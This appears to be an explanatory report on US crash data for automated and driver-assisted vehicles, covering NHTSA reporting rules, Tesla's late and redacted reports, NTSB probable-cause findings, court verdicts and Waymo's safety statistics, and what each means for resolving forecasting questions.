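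The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected to the order in its current form. It argued that NHTSA had underestimated the work, because a manufacturer has to check every crash it hears about to find the few it must report. Carmakers sent NHTSA about 18,000 crash claims and notices a year between 2018 and 2022 under separate rules. The Alliance wanted the agency to stop collecting Level 2 reports, cut the 30-second window to five seconds, as in an international regulation on driver assistance, and count the five-day deadline in business days. It also complained that the data were of limited use for analysis without the number of vehicles or the miles driven. Its members hold most of those numbers, though it offered to support a national data repository if states and cities could no longer impose separate reporting rules.

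Consumer Reports supported renewal and asked for more disclosure. It accepted that some technical details might be trade secrets, but argued that the details of a crash on a public road should "rarely, if ever, be considered confidential". In its January 2026 survey of 2,228 American adults, 89% said companies should have to report collisions involving their self-driving vehicles to regulators. Other commenters wanted NHTSA to collect mileage data or have someone independent verify the reports.

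NHTSA kept the order unchanged. It said that Level 2 reports had informed numerous investigations, and that it wanted reports while the evidence was fresh, which verification would delay. It rejected a shorter window partly because reports would be harder to compare with those from earlier years. It had changed the damage threshold and the rules on duplicates a year earlier despite the same concern, but a five-second window would probably have made comparisons even harder. That window would have excluded every crash in which the driver took control 10 or 20 seconds before impact, including serious ones.

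On 26 May 2026 NHTSA announced that it was sending the renewal to OMB and allowed another 30 days for comments. The order itself lasts for three years from 24 April 2025. NHTSA plans to make the order a permanent regulation but had not published a proposal by the time of the May notice. A forecast about crash reports in 2029 therefore depends on a rule that doesn't exist yet, and NHTSA may change the thresholds again when it writes the rule.

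### Tesla's late reports

On 19 August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit query (AQ25002) to examine whether Tesla's crash reporting complied with the order, according to the agency's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025). The agency had identified numerous Tesla reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier, most of which Tesla should have reported within one or five days of receiving notice. Tesla had submitted many of these reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis (NHTSA, 2025).

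Tesla said that a problem with its data collection had caused the delays and that it had since fixed the problem, according to NHTSA's filing as reported by Claims Journal (2025). The explanation is plausible, but such a failure would also be worrying. Tesla reports far more Level 2 crashes than anyone else, so an unnoticed fault in its systems could make the national total fall sharply for months, which would look like a safety improvement to a forecaster watching the total.

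The first version of NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter of 25 September, lists 123 late reports. For each one, NHTSA asked when Tesla first received notice and why the report took so long. It also asked for a history of system outages since August 2021 and details of any faults in the cars' communication equipment that had kept crash data from reaching the company. The 123 reports are about 3% of the 3,763 that Electrek counted in July 2026, but the list can only include crashes that Tesla eventually reported.

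NHTSA had reason to suspect that other crash reports were missing, because it had received allegations that customers had told Tesla about crashes with Autopilot or FSD engaged and that Tesla might not have reported them. In the September letter, it demanded a list of every such crash since August 2021. Two weeks later, NHTSA dropped that demand in a new version of the letter, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), dated 10 October. It instead asked Tesla to explain how it handles complaints and lawsuits, and in particular what it does when its own data, such as telemetry, do not support a customer's allegation.

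The order requires a report even when the allegation is unverified. If a company waited for telemetry to confirm each complaint, its reports would contain fewer false attributions but would also omit crashes for which the telemetry had failed. NHTSA has not said that Tesla does this. It asked about Tesla's process instead of demanding a list, which made the request easier to answer, but the answer will be less useful for estimating how many crashes are missing.

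In the October letter, NHTSA also asked why Tesla had not reported under the order a crash that killed four people. The Independent had reported on 8 September that Tesla blamed a drunk driver for the crash. The agency also asked whether Tesla had finished searching "older data" from sources that had failed to flag crashes as intended. Any crash found in such a search enters the files long after it happened. If a question counts crashes by the month they happened, its total could therefore be revised after resolution, while a count of reports by submission date would surge when a batch arrived.

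Tesla sent an initial response on 21 November 2025, along with a letter, *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), in which it asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts secret "in perpetuity". Electrek's page, last updated on 15 October 2026, describes Tesla as under investigation over its crash reporting. More than a year after the inquiry began, the public explanation for the delays is still Tesla's one-line account of a data problem. A company that fails to report on time, fully or truthfully can face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

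### Redacted reports

A report filed on time may still reveal little about the crash. Companies may claim confidentiality for the software version, the narrative and whether the car was within its intended operating conditions, but NHTSA tells them to keep such claims narrow. A company must bracket the specific words in the narrative that it considers secret and send the agency a justification. NHTSA then withholds the material until its chief counsel has ruled on the claim, so a redaction in the public file doesn't mean that NHTSA has agreed that the information is a trade secret.

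Tesla has redacted the narrative in 99.9% of its 3,763 reports, according to Electrek, so the public can read only about four. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of theirs. Most of Tesla's reports also list the severity of the crash as "Unknown", so an administrator resolving a question about serious injuries in Tesla crashes would get a number that was far too low by counting only confirmed injuries.

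Electrek's 99.9% figure covers every year since 2019, although the order dates from 2021. The pre-2021 cases are presumably crashes that Tesla heard about after the order took effect, since the duty to report depends on when a company learns of a crash.

Tesla argued for secrecy in its letter about the audit query, saying that the material would show competitors how its software works, how its cars transmit data and how it investigates incidents. It also said that "nefarious actors" would use the material to damage its brand. Tesla relied on a 2019 Supreme Court ruling, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, under which commercial information is confidential if its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The letter concerned Tesla's answers to NHTSA, but the company has made a similar argument about crash reports. It said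 it would "suffer financial harm" if the data became public, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*.

The argument for withholding software versions has some merit, because a competitor could use them to track how each release performs. The argument for withholding entire narratives is much weaker. Other carmakers publish theirs without obvious harm, and a description of which car hit which rarely reveals how the software works. NHTSA says that federal law prevents it from releasing confidential business information, even to state governments. It has promised to keep reviewing whether it can release more.

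Tesla had redacted every narrative in the crash reports from its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, whose cars appear in the ADS file, while Waymo, Zoox and every other ADS operator published theirs. In 2026 Tesla weakened its case for redaction by filing new versions of all 17 reports with the narratives restored. Readers can now compare each report with and without its narrative.

Before the release of the narratives, readers knew that 17 crashes had happened with the system engaged, along with details such as speed and the object hit. The narratives show that in six, another road user hit a stopped Tesla. In five, the car was driving itself and touched something stationary, such as a metal chain across a car park entrance or a wooden electricity pole. In two, the car got stuck and a remote human operator took over. One operator drove it into a fence and the other into a construction barricade.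 The remaining four included a collision with a dog and a puncture that led to contact with a curb.

A count of ADS crashes would include all 17, even the two in which a person was driving, while a count of those the automation caused might include about five, plus any rear-end collisions to which hesitant driving had contributed. Electrek, which had criticised Tesla's secrecy for months, concluded that most of the crashes were not the system's fault. Tesla wrote the narratives itself, so they are not independent findings, but they included several details that embarrassed the company. The redactions had hidden evidence both for and against Tesla.

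### Matching reports to known deaths

Tesla has not restored the narratives in its Level 2 reports, so Electrek has been trying to identify the crashes from the details that remain. The redacted reports still show the town, month, vehicle, type of road, speed before the crash and time of day. Electrek searches the local news for a fatal crash that matches, converts the reported time from UTC to local time and compares it with the time the police gave. It also checks that no other crash that month fits the description.

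In one case from Moraine, Ohio, a vehicle killed a 55-year-old motorcyclist, Leonidas Davis, at a junction. Police put the crash at about 8:15 p.m., and local reports called the vehicle a sedan without mentioning Tesla. The federal file contained a fatal collision in Moraine between a motorcycle and a 2024 Model X with driver assistance engaged, at 00:09 UTC, or about 8:09 p.m. local time. Electrek found that this was the only fatal motorcycle crash in the town that month. NHTSA withholds the day, so the time alone could fit any evening in the month, but together the details make a coincidence very unlikely.

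By 15 October 2026, Electrek had matched nine fatal crashes in this way. News coverage had presented all of them as ordinary accidents, without mentioning Autopilot or FSD. In Clute, Texas, police suggested that a 23-year-old driver might have had a medical episode before leaving the road. Tesla's report recorded that driver assistance was engaged at 104 mph, a speed missing from the public account. Electrek noted that the file did not show which of Tesla's two systems was on, because the software version was redacted.

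These cases are a serious problem for forecasting questions that rely on the news. A question asking whether credible media would report a death in a Tesla with driver assistance engaged in one of these towns would have resolved NO, but it would have resolved YES if it had named NHTSA's Level 2 file as its source. Reporters covering the crash had the victim's name but no information about the automation, which NHTSA's public file recorded without naming the victim.

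Federal crash data can also be late. Electrek noticed news of a fatal crash in Vineland, New Jersey, in which a Model Y crossed the median and killed a school board member, Phillip Eastman, but NHTSA's data at first had no matching report. One appeared in the next release, with driver assistance listed as engaged. A forecaster who had checked only the earlier release would have had good reason to conclude that the assistance was off.

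The nine matches can't show how many other fatal crashes remain unidentified. Electrek can identify only crashes that the local press covered in enough detail, and it openly campaigns against Tesla's redactions, so it has an interest in striking cases. Some of its inferences also go beyond the data. For example, it suggests that a Tesla that ran a stop sign was probably using FSD, although the field that would confirm this is redacted. The matches themselves are more convincing because anyone can compare the public fields with the news reports.

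Electrek's overall totals are harder to reconcile with NHTSA's. If Tesla's nearly 4,000 reports are 85% of the total, the whole industry has filed about 4,700 Level 2 reports since the order began. But NHTSA expects 3,704 a year, and said in May 2026 that this was consistent with what it had received under the new rules. Both can be right only if reports have risen very steeply or the two count different things, such as crashes and filings. Anyone writing a question with a numerical threshold should count the rows in NHTSA's files and state whether updates and duplicates are included.

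A successful match doesn't establish what caused the crash. In Mesa, Arizona, another car ran into the back of a Tesla that had stopped on a motorway at 3 a.m., killing the Tesla's driver. The report shows that driver assistance was engaged and the car's speed was 0 mph. It doesn't show whether the software stopped the car, the driver did, or something had already gone wrong with one of them. Tesla holds video that might show which of these happened.

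## Who decides what caused a crash

Tesla's report on the Mesa crash establishes that driver assistance was on, but not why the car had stopped. Working that out requires access to the evidence, and the NTSB is often best placed to do it. Its investigators examine the vehicles, the recorded data and the company's internal procedures before the board votes on a formal statement of cause. NHTSA, the police and juries may consider the same crash, but each decides a different issue. A forecasting question that asks only whether AI "caused" a death could resolve differently depending on whose conclusion the administrator uses.

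### How the NTSB reaches a finding

The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, but it investigates only significant road accidents and some road incidents that raise important safety issues. Most fatal car crashes therefore never receive an official probable cause. Luck also affects which crashes the NTSB investigates. It learned of the Philadelphia BlueCruise crash a month after it happened, when a state police officer asked one of its investigators whether the agency had experience with the system.

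Investigators rely on the companies involved for technical help, under what the NTSB calls the party system. Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transportation department were parties to the investigation of the 2018 Uber crash, and Ford was a party to both BlueCruise investigations. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, companies may not send lawyers, and their staff report to the NTSB while they work on the case. The parties check the factual reports for accuracy and may propose their own findings of cause, but they take no part in the analysis. Investigators therefore depend on companies for data but draw their own conclusions. The NTSB criticised both Uber and the Arizona department in its findings on the 2018 crash.

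After the preliminary report, the NTSB may hold a hearing to gather more evidence, but board members do not deliberate there. Investigators' factual reports go into a public file called the docket, which can appear shortly before the final decision. Staff then draft a report with a proposed probable cause. According to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*, either the director of the relevant office approves the draft or the board members debate and adopt it at a public meeting.

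The NTSB publishes its ruling before its full reasoning. On 31 March 2026, when the board voted on the BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB released a synopsis with the findings and probable causes but not the rationale, and marked it as subject to editing. The full report was due several weeks later. A forecasting question that closes between the two releases could resolve on the synopsis, unless its criteria require the final report.

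A final NTSB report gives the probable cause, which is the main explanation of why the crash happened, and then lists contributing factors. It also includes numbered findings, some of which describe failures not mentioned in either. An administrator who reads only the probable cause can therefore miss a software failure that the NTSB documented in detail.

The NTSB does not assign fault or legal liability. Federal law also bars litigants from using any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a civil suit for damages over the accident. Injured people have to prove their case with other evidence, so a jury, which does not see the report, can reach a different conclusion. This rule does not apply to forecasting platforms, which can treat the report as decisive.

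### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV from Uber's self-driving unit hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was still developing the SUV's automated driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

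| Seconds before impact | How the system classified Herzberg | What the car or operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Not yet detected | The operator looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | The car continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | No change |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object, either standing still or moving along the next lane | No change |
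| 2.6 to 2.5 | A bicycle, at first standing still and then moving along the next lane | No change |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The system planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | The system recognised an emergency but held back braking for one second |
| About 1 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | The operator looked up |
| 0.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | The system sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
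| 0.02 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | The operator turned the wheel, with the car at 39 mph |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movement and predicted her path afresh. It therefore kept treating her as stationary, or as traffic in the next lane, while she walked steadily towards the car's path.

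Uber had also limited how the system could respond to an emergency. The company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so it programmed a one-second delay in which the system would check the hazard or the operator would take over. The operator received no alert when this delay began. If the system then calculated that it could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, it would sound an alert and slow gradually rather than brake hard to reduce the impact.

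These limits probably mattered. Based on the recorded speeds, the car had about 22 metres left when the system recognised the emergency. Tempe police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which gives a stopping distance of about 21 metres from its speed at that moment. Even with a fraction of a second's delay before the brakes took hold, immediate full braking would have brought the car almost to a stop by the time it reached Herzberg.

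The Volvo's own emergency braking might have done better, but Uber disabled it whenever the ADS was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated the braking system's response to 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. The system avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had a stake in this result and assumed that its sensors would work perfectly, so the simulation is weaker evidence than the data recorded in the car.

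The operator had been streaming a television programme on her phone. She was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and she looked that way 23 times in the last three minutes. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had stopped putting a second person in each test car, and it rarely checked the recordings from the camera facing the operator.

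Twenty months after the crash, the board found that its probable cause was "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and the automated system, because she was "visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It listed these contributing factors:

- Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, its ineffective oversight of operators and its lack of measures against automation complacency (the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works), all of which the board blamed on an inadequate safety culture
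- Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs
- the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing

### Whether AI caused it

The software's failure to recognise Herzberg appears in a numbered finding that Uber had not adequately managed its system's limitations, "including the system's inability in this crash to correctly classify" a pedestrian and predict her path. The failure is not in the probable cause, and the contributing factors cover only Uber's management of the risk.

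A forecasting question on whether the NTSB would name an AI system in the probable cause would have resolved NO. A question on whether an automated system was driving when someone died would have resolved YES almost at once. A question on whether the NTSB found that AI "contributed" would have been much harder to resolve. A strict administrator could rule NO because every contributing factor is about people or organisations, while another could rule YES because Uber's poor risk assessment was dangerous only because the software was unreliable.

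YES is the better answer to whether AI contributed to the death, in the ordinary sense of "contributed". The system was driving, and for more than four seconds it misjudged a person in plain view of its sensors, then withheld braking. However, the board found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It expected failures from an experimental system, so it concentrated on whether Uber had adequate safeguards against them. This approach is sensible for an agency trying to prevent the next crash, but it makes the board's finding of probable cause a poor measure of whether the software failed.

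If the car had been empty, the same software error could have led to a different finding of probable cause, because investigators would have had no operator to blame and would have had to look to the software, the company or the pedestrian. Bruce Landsberg, then the board's vice chairman, agreed with the decision but added a statement that "automation played a significant part". He also wrote that humans could have prevented the crash but did not.

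A "malfunction" test would be as hard to apply here as it is to the 737 MAX's flight-control software. The automated driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and its handling of pedestrians and its delayed braking resulted from its design.

The public evidence also changed during the investigation. The NTSB's preliminary report recorded the operator's claim that she had not used either of her phones until after the crash. Streaming records later contradicted that claim. About two weeks before the vote, Fortune (2019) covered newly released NTSB documents that described the software's repeated misclassifications and its lack of any provision for jaywalkers. A forecaster who read that coverage could easily have expected the board to blame the software. The facts in the documents were correct, but they gave little indication of how the board would rank the causes.

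### Level 2 crashes

Five days after the Tempe crash, Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died in Mountain View, California, in a Tesla Model X with Autopilot engaged. The Almanac reports that the car veered left into the wedge of road between diverging lanes and hit a concrete barrier at over 70 mph. The crash cushion in front of the barrier was already damaged, and Huang would probably have survived if it had been working.

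In *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), the NTSB included both the system and the driver in the probable cause. Autopilot steered the car into the gore area because of the system's limitations, and Huang did not respond, probably because he was distracted by a phone game and relied too much on Autopilot. This is much closer to a finding that AI caused a death than the Tempe finding was, even though Autopilot is only a Level 2 system and Uber was testing an ADS.

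The two BlueCruise crashes happened eight days apart in 2024. In San Antonio, a Ford in hands-free mode hit a Honda stopped in the middle lane of a motorway, killing the Honda's driver. In Philadelphia, another Ford hit two stopped cars, killing their drivers. The NTSB covered both crashes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

| Crash | Date of crash | Date of final finding | Months between | Probable cause | Role of automation in the contributing factors |
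|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | 18 March 2018 | 19 November 2019 | 20 | The operator's failure to monitor the road and the system | Only through Uber's management of the risk |
| Mountain View | 23 March 2018 | 25 February 2020 | 23 | Autopilot's steering and the driver's lack of response | Tesla's ineffective monitoring of driver engagement |
| San Antonio | 24 February 2024 | 31 March 2026 | 25 | The driver's failure to respond, because of distraction that stemmed from overreliance on BlueCruise | The system's inability to detect and respond to the stopped car |
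| Philadelphia | 3 March 2024 | 31 March 2026 | 25 | The driver's failure to respond, because of alcohol and distraction that stemmed from overreliance on BlueCruise and misuse of it | Ford's poor integration of speed control, which permitted excessive speed |

Only the Mountain View finding named an action by the automation as part of the probable cause. Four crashes that the NTSB chose for their importance can't establish how often it would make such a finding, but they show that its findings can differ even when each crash involved a distracted human who was supposed to be supervising.

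The San Antonio crash shows how hard it can be to separate human and machine failures. In the last five seconds before the crash, the driver looked at the road for at most 0.4 seconds in total and spent most of the rest looking at his navigation screen. Ford's driver-monitoring system still rated him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. It warned drivers only after they had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds reset the timer. The NTSB blamed the driver's distraction for the crash but also found that this design did not effectively prevent distraction.

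BlueCruise also did not brake for the Honda. Ford had designed its adaptive cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it did not slow for vehicles the sensors had never detected moving, because false detections at long range could cause sudden braking. Emergency braking, a separate function, was switched on but did not activate either. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect systems of that generation to recognise a stationary car reliably at such speeds at night.

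Investigators could not fully explain why the emergency braking did not activate. The module that should have stored sensor detections and forward camera images recorded nothing about the crash. Ford suggested the module had lost power. No federal rule requires carmakers to record this kind of data, so even a two-year investigation with the manufacturer's help may leave the software's role partly unknown.

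Ford responded publicly that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", KTVZ reported. This is compatible with the NTSB's conclusion that BlueCruise's inability to detect the Honda contributed to the San Antonio crash, since a system without defects can still be unable to handle a common hazard. A forecasting question about "failure" could therefore resolve yes or no based on the same report.

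### The open Waymo cases

The NTSB is also investigating Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, in a case about cars that illegally passed school buses in Austin, Texas. The NTSB's preliminary account (2026) describes a Waymo that passed a bus that was loading students on 12 January 2026. The NTSB later added a 25 March incident to this investigation, according to Talk1370. A separate case in another state involves a Waymo that hit a pedestrian (Land Line, 2026).

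The NTSB had published preliminary findings on both cases by March but had not determined a probable cause in either. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report on the school bus incidents to take 12 to 24 months, so it will probably come out in 2027 or early 2028.

The trade magazine School Bus Fleet went further than the NTSB with its headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). Investigators had reported an error by a remote assistance worker, as the article said, but the NTSB had labelled its information preliminary and subject to change. An administrator who accepted the headline as a final determination would resolve the question at least a year early. In its final report, the NTSB might still emphasise the worker's mistake, or it might examine why the car depended on a remote worker to recognise a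 stopped school bus.

### Defects, violations and shares of fault

NHTSA's defect investigators look for a safety problem in a product, so they usually examine a whole fleet. On 23 January 2026, Waymo reported to NHTSA that one of its cars had struck a child near a school. Five days later, the agency opened an investigation (2026) covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles with the same driving system. Its earlier investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, began with a media report about an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025.

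Reuters (2026) reports that Waymo recalled its vehicles that December, after Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. The recall came less than three months after the Atlanta incident, far sooner than the NTSB could have determined a cause. It would have been good evidence for a question about whether Waymo's software had a safety problem. But a recall doesn't establish that the defect caused any particular injury, and the incidents in January and March suggest that this one did not fully fix the problem.

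The NTSB can recommend changes to NHTSA but cannot order them. In 2017 it asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report the miles driven with automation on, which would have supplied the mileage missing from the crash files. In March 2026 the NTSB closed that recommendation and classified NHTSA's response as unacceptable. It now wants Level 2 cars to automatically notify their manufacturers of reportable crashes.

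Police look for violations of the law. They examined the driver in the Philadelphia crash mainly to find out whether she was drunk. A hospital test about three and a half hours after the crash measured her alcohol level at 0.126 grams per decilitre, above Pennsylvania's limit of 0.08, although that limit applies to tests within two hours of driving. Prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and in March 2026 the case had no trial date, Newsday reported. A conviction would not rule out a role for BlueCruise in the crash.

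The police also use the term "probable cause", but to mean enough reason to make an arrest or carry out a search. After the Tempe crash, a police drug specialist examined the operator and found no probable cause to take a blood sample. The NTSB later named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash. Both statements were correct, but someone searching the records for the phrase could easily confuse them.

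Civil juries divide responsibility among the people and companies involved. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the jury considered a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered severe injuries.

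In August 2025, more than six years later, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, according to Claims Journal (2026). It ordered the company to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. With a 33% share, a question on whether Autopilot was the main cause would resolve NO, but a question on whether a jury had held Tesla partly responsible would resolve YES.

Even from the YES, we would learn little about the software, because the jury assigned its 33% to Tesla rather than to Autopilot. Value the Markets reported that the plaintiffs' lead lawyer argued the name "Autopilot" showed the company was willing to mislead people. The 33% could therefore reflect marketing or missing safeguards as well as how the car drove.

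The plaintiffs also accused Tesla of hiding or losing data and video from the seconds before the collision, and a specialist working for them recovered the data from the car's computer. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake and had not thought the data was there. The jury might have had much less evidence if the plaintiffs had accepted the company's original answer. Few crash victims have the money or the reason to pursue data that a manufacturer says it cannot find.

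Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to throw out the verdict. She refused in February 2026 and wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla then appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. On 9 July, three state attorneys general, a coalition of business groups and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed briefs supporting the company. According to Electrek, the attorneys general asked the court to rule for Tesla or order a new trial or, failing that, to reduce the punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which led the business coalition, lists the appeal as pending.

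One of the Chamber's objections is that the verdict expands product liability law by requiring carmakers to adopt features that are not standard. The appeals court could accept that argument and overturn the verdict without deciding anything new about what happened in Key Largo. If a platform had already resolved a question YES based on the verdict, it would probably keep that resolution after a reversal, because the jury had found Tesla partly responsible at the time.

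| Body | Question asked | Standard of proof | Usual delay | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Why did the crash happen, and how can others prevent another one? | No courtroom standard; the board votes on the evidence and the staff's analysis | About a month for preliminary facts; 20 to 25 months for the final findings above | Preliminary report, docket, findings, probable cause and recommendations |
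| NHTSA's defect investigators | Does the vehicle or its software have a safety defect? | Evidence of an unreasonable safety risk, without having to prove what caused a particular crash | Days or weeks to open a case; months or years to close it | Notices opening and closing investigations, and recall documents |
| Police and prosecutors | Did someone break the law? | Probable cause for an arrest; proof beyond reasonable doubt for a conviction | Days or weeks for a crash report; often years for a trial | Crash reports, charges and verdicts, with some evidence withheld |
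| Civil jury | Who was at fault, by what share, and what do they owe? | More likely than not, with a higher standard for punitive damages in many states | Several years; more than six in *Benavides*, before the appeal | Verdict, damages and many court filings; settlements are often confidential |

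## Safety figures published by vehicle companies

Some vehicle companies publish safety figures for their whole fleets every few months, whereas an NTSB finding or a jury verdict can take years and covers only one or two crashes. The companies can also supply the mileage missing from the federal crash files. Most of these figures compare a company's crash rate with that of human drivers. The company chooses which crashes count, which miles to include, which human drivers to use as the benchmark, and how to allow for human crashes that were not reported to the police.

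### How Waymo builds its comparison

Waymo's Safety Impact hub, a web page with downloadable data, covers 271.3 million miles that the company's cars drove without a human driver through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
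| Air bag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports it files under NHTSA's Standing General Order, regardless of fault. It excludes crashes in which its car was legally parked or was not hit, because police data would not count a human-driven car in those circumstances. A crash that a Waymo car contributed to without contact can therefore appear in NHTSA's data but not in Waymo's comparison with human drivers. The exclusion makes the counts for Waymo and human-driven cars consistent, but it would also hide any tendency of driverless cars to cause crashes among other road users.

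The human benchmark comes from police records and traffic estimates for the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes in this benchmark because its own rate counts each of its vehicles involved in a crash. Police across the United States recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. There were therefore 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a driverless fleet's vehicle rate with the human crash rate of 1.9 would make the fleet look far worse than it was.

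Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed papers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the first, covering 7.1 million miles, found an 80% lower rate of injury crashes and a 55% lower rate of police-reported crashes. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that a later paper, covering 56.7 million miles, found 85% fewer serious injuries. The reduction in serious injuries shown on the hub then rose to 92% at Waymo's 170-million-mile update and to 94% when the company passed 220 million miles (Waymo, 2026).

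The apparent steady improvement is uncertain because the latest figure, a 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes, is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 predicted by the benchmark. One more crash would lower the reduction to 93%. Waymo relies on police reports to identify serious injuries and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time, so a crash could be added to the count after publication. Rounding could also determine how the question "Will Waymo report at least 95% fewer serious-injury crashes?" resolves, because the hub's headline gives a 95% reduction and a chart on the same page gives 94.82%.

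### Crashes that police never record

NHTSA estimates that police receive no report of 60% of crashes that cause only property damage and 32% of those that cause injuries. Driverless taxis have sensors that detect nearly every contact, and their operators must report crashes far smaller than those most drivers would report. If Waymo compared its reports directly with police records, its cars would look less safe relative to human drivers than they are, because its records are more complete.

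Waymo therefore raises the human rate for injury crashes. If police record 68 of every 100 such crashes, dividing the recorded rate by 0.68 estimates the true rate. Multiplying the published 3.77 by 0.68 gives an uncorrected rate of about 2.56 per million miles. The table shows how Waymo's result would change under other assumptions about the share of crashes that police miss.

| Human injury crashes missing from police records | Human rate per million miles | Waymo's reduction | Injury crashes avoided over 271.3 million miles |
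|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.56 | 74% | About 510 |
| 20% | 3.20 | 79% | About 690 |
| 32% (Waymo's assumption) | 3.77 | 82% | About 840 |
| 50% | 5.13 | 87% | About 1,210 |

Waymo is well ahead in every row, so the correction doesn't create its advantage. But the estimated number of crashes avoided more than doubles from the top row to the bottom.

The usual confidence interval doesn't cover uncertainty in the correction for under-reporting. Waymo's rate implies about 182 injury crashes, and chance variation in a count of that size gives a 95% interval of roughly 79% to 85% for the reduction, which excludes the uncorrected 74%. Waymo acknowledges that it can't easily compute an interval for the correction, because NHTSA's estimate combines several sources. It also acknowledges that under-reporting may differ from city to city. Waymo doesn't correct the air-bag crash figures, because it lacks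 a good estimate, and it doesn't correct the serious-injury figures either. If police miss some of those crashes too, the comparison understates Waymo's advantage.

Minor crashes are much harder to compare. *Method for recovering data on unreported low-severity crashes* (2025) estimates that 77% of passenger vehicles in rear-end crashes with only property damage go unreported, compared with NHTSA's general figure of 60%. Suppose police record two minor crashes per million miles among human drivers and a driverless fleet reports four. Without a correction, the fleet appears to crash twice as often as people do. If 60% of human crashes go unreported, the human rate rises to five and the fleet crashes 20% less often than people do. If 77% go unreported, the human rate rises to 8.7 and the fleet crashes 54% less often.

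### An outside check on Waymo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research organisation, avoided the correction by adjusting the driverless figures instead. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the narratives of 736 federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They concluded that a reasonable person would or might have reported only 22% of them. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in that period, and the human rate of police-reported crashes in the same areas was 4.06 per million miles.

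| Driverless Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every crash in the sample | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Those a person would, or might, report | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Only those a person would clearly report | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The researchers used the middle row to be cautious. Its 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 60% to 75%. A forecaster who divided the reports by the miles without any adjustment would get the top row, which points to the opposite conclusion about Waymo's safety.

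Their judgments were subjective, and many of the narratives lacked detail, but there is some evidence that the judgments were sensible. The federal reports mentioned police involvement in 68% of the crashes coded as clearly reportable and in only 16% of those coded as not reportable. The researchers also concluded that nobody can keep reading reports one by one as fleets grow, so this check may not be available for long.

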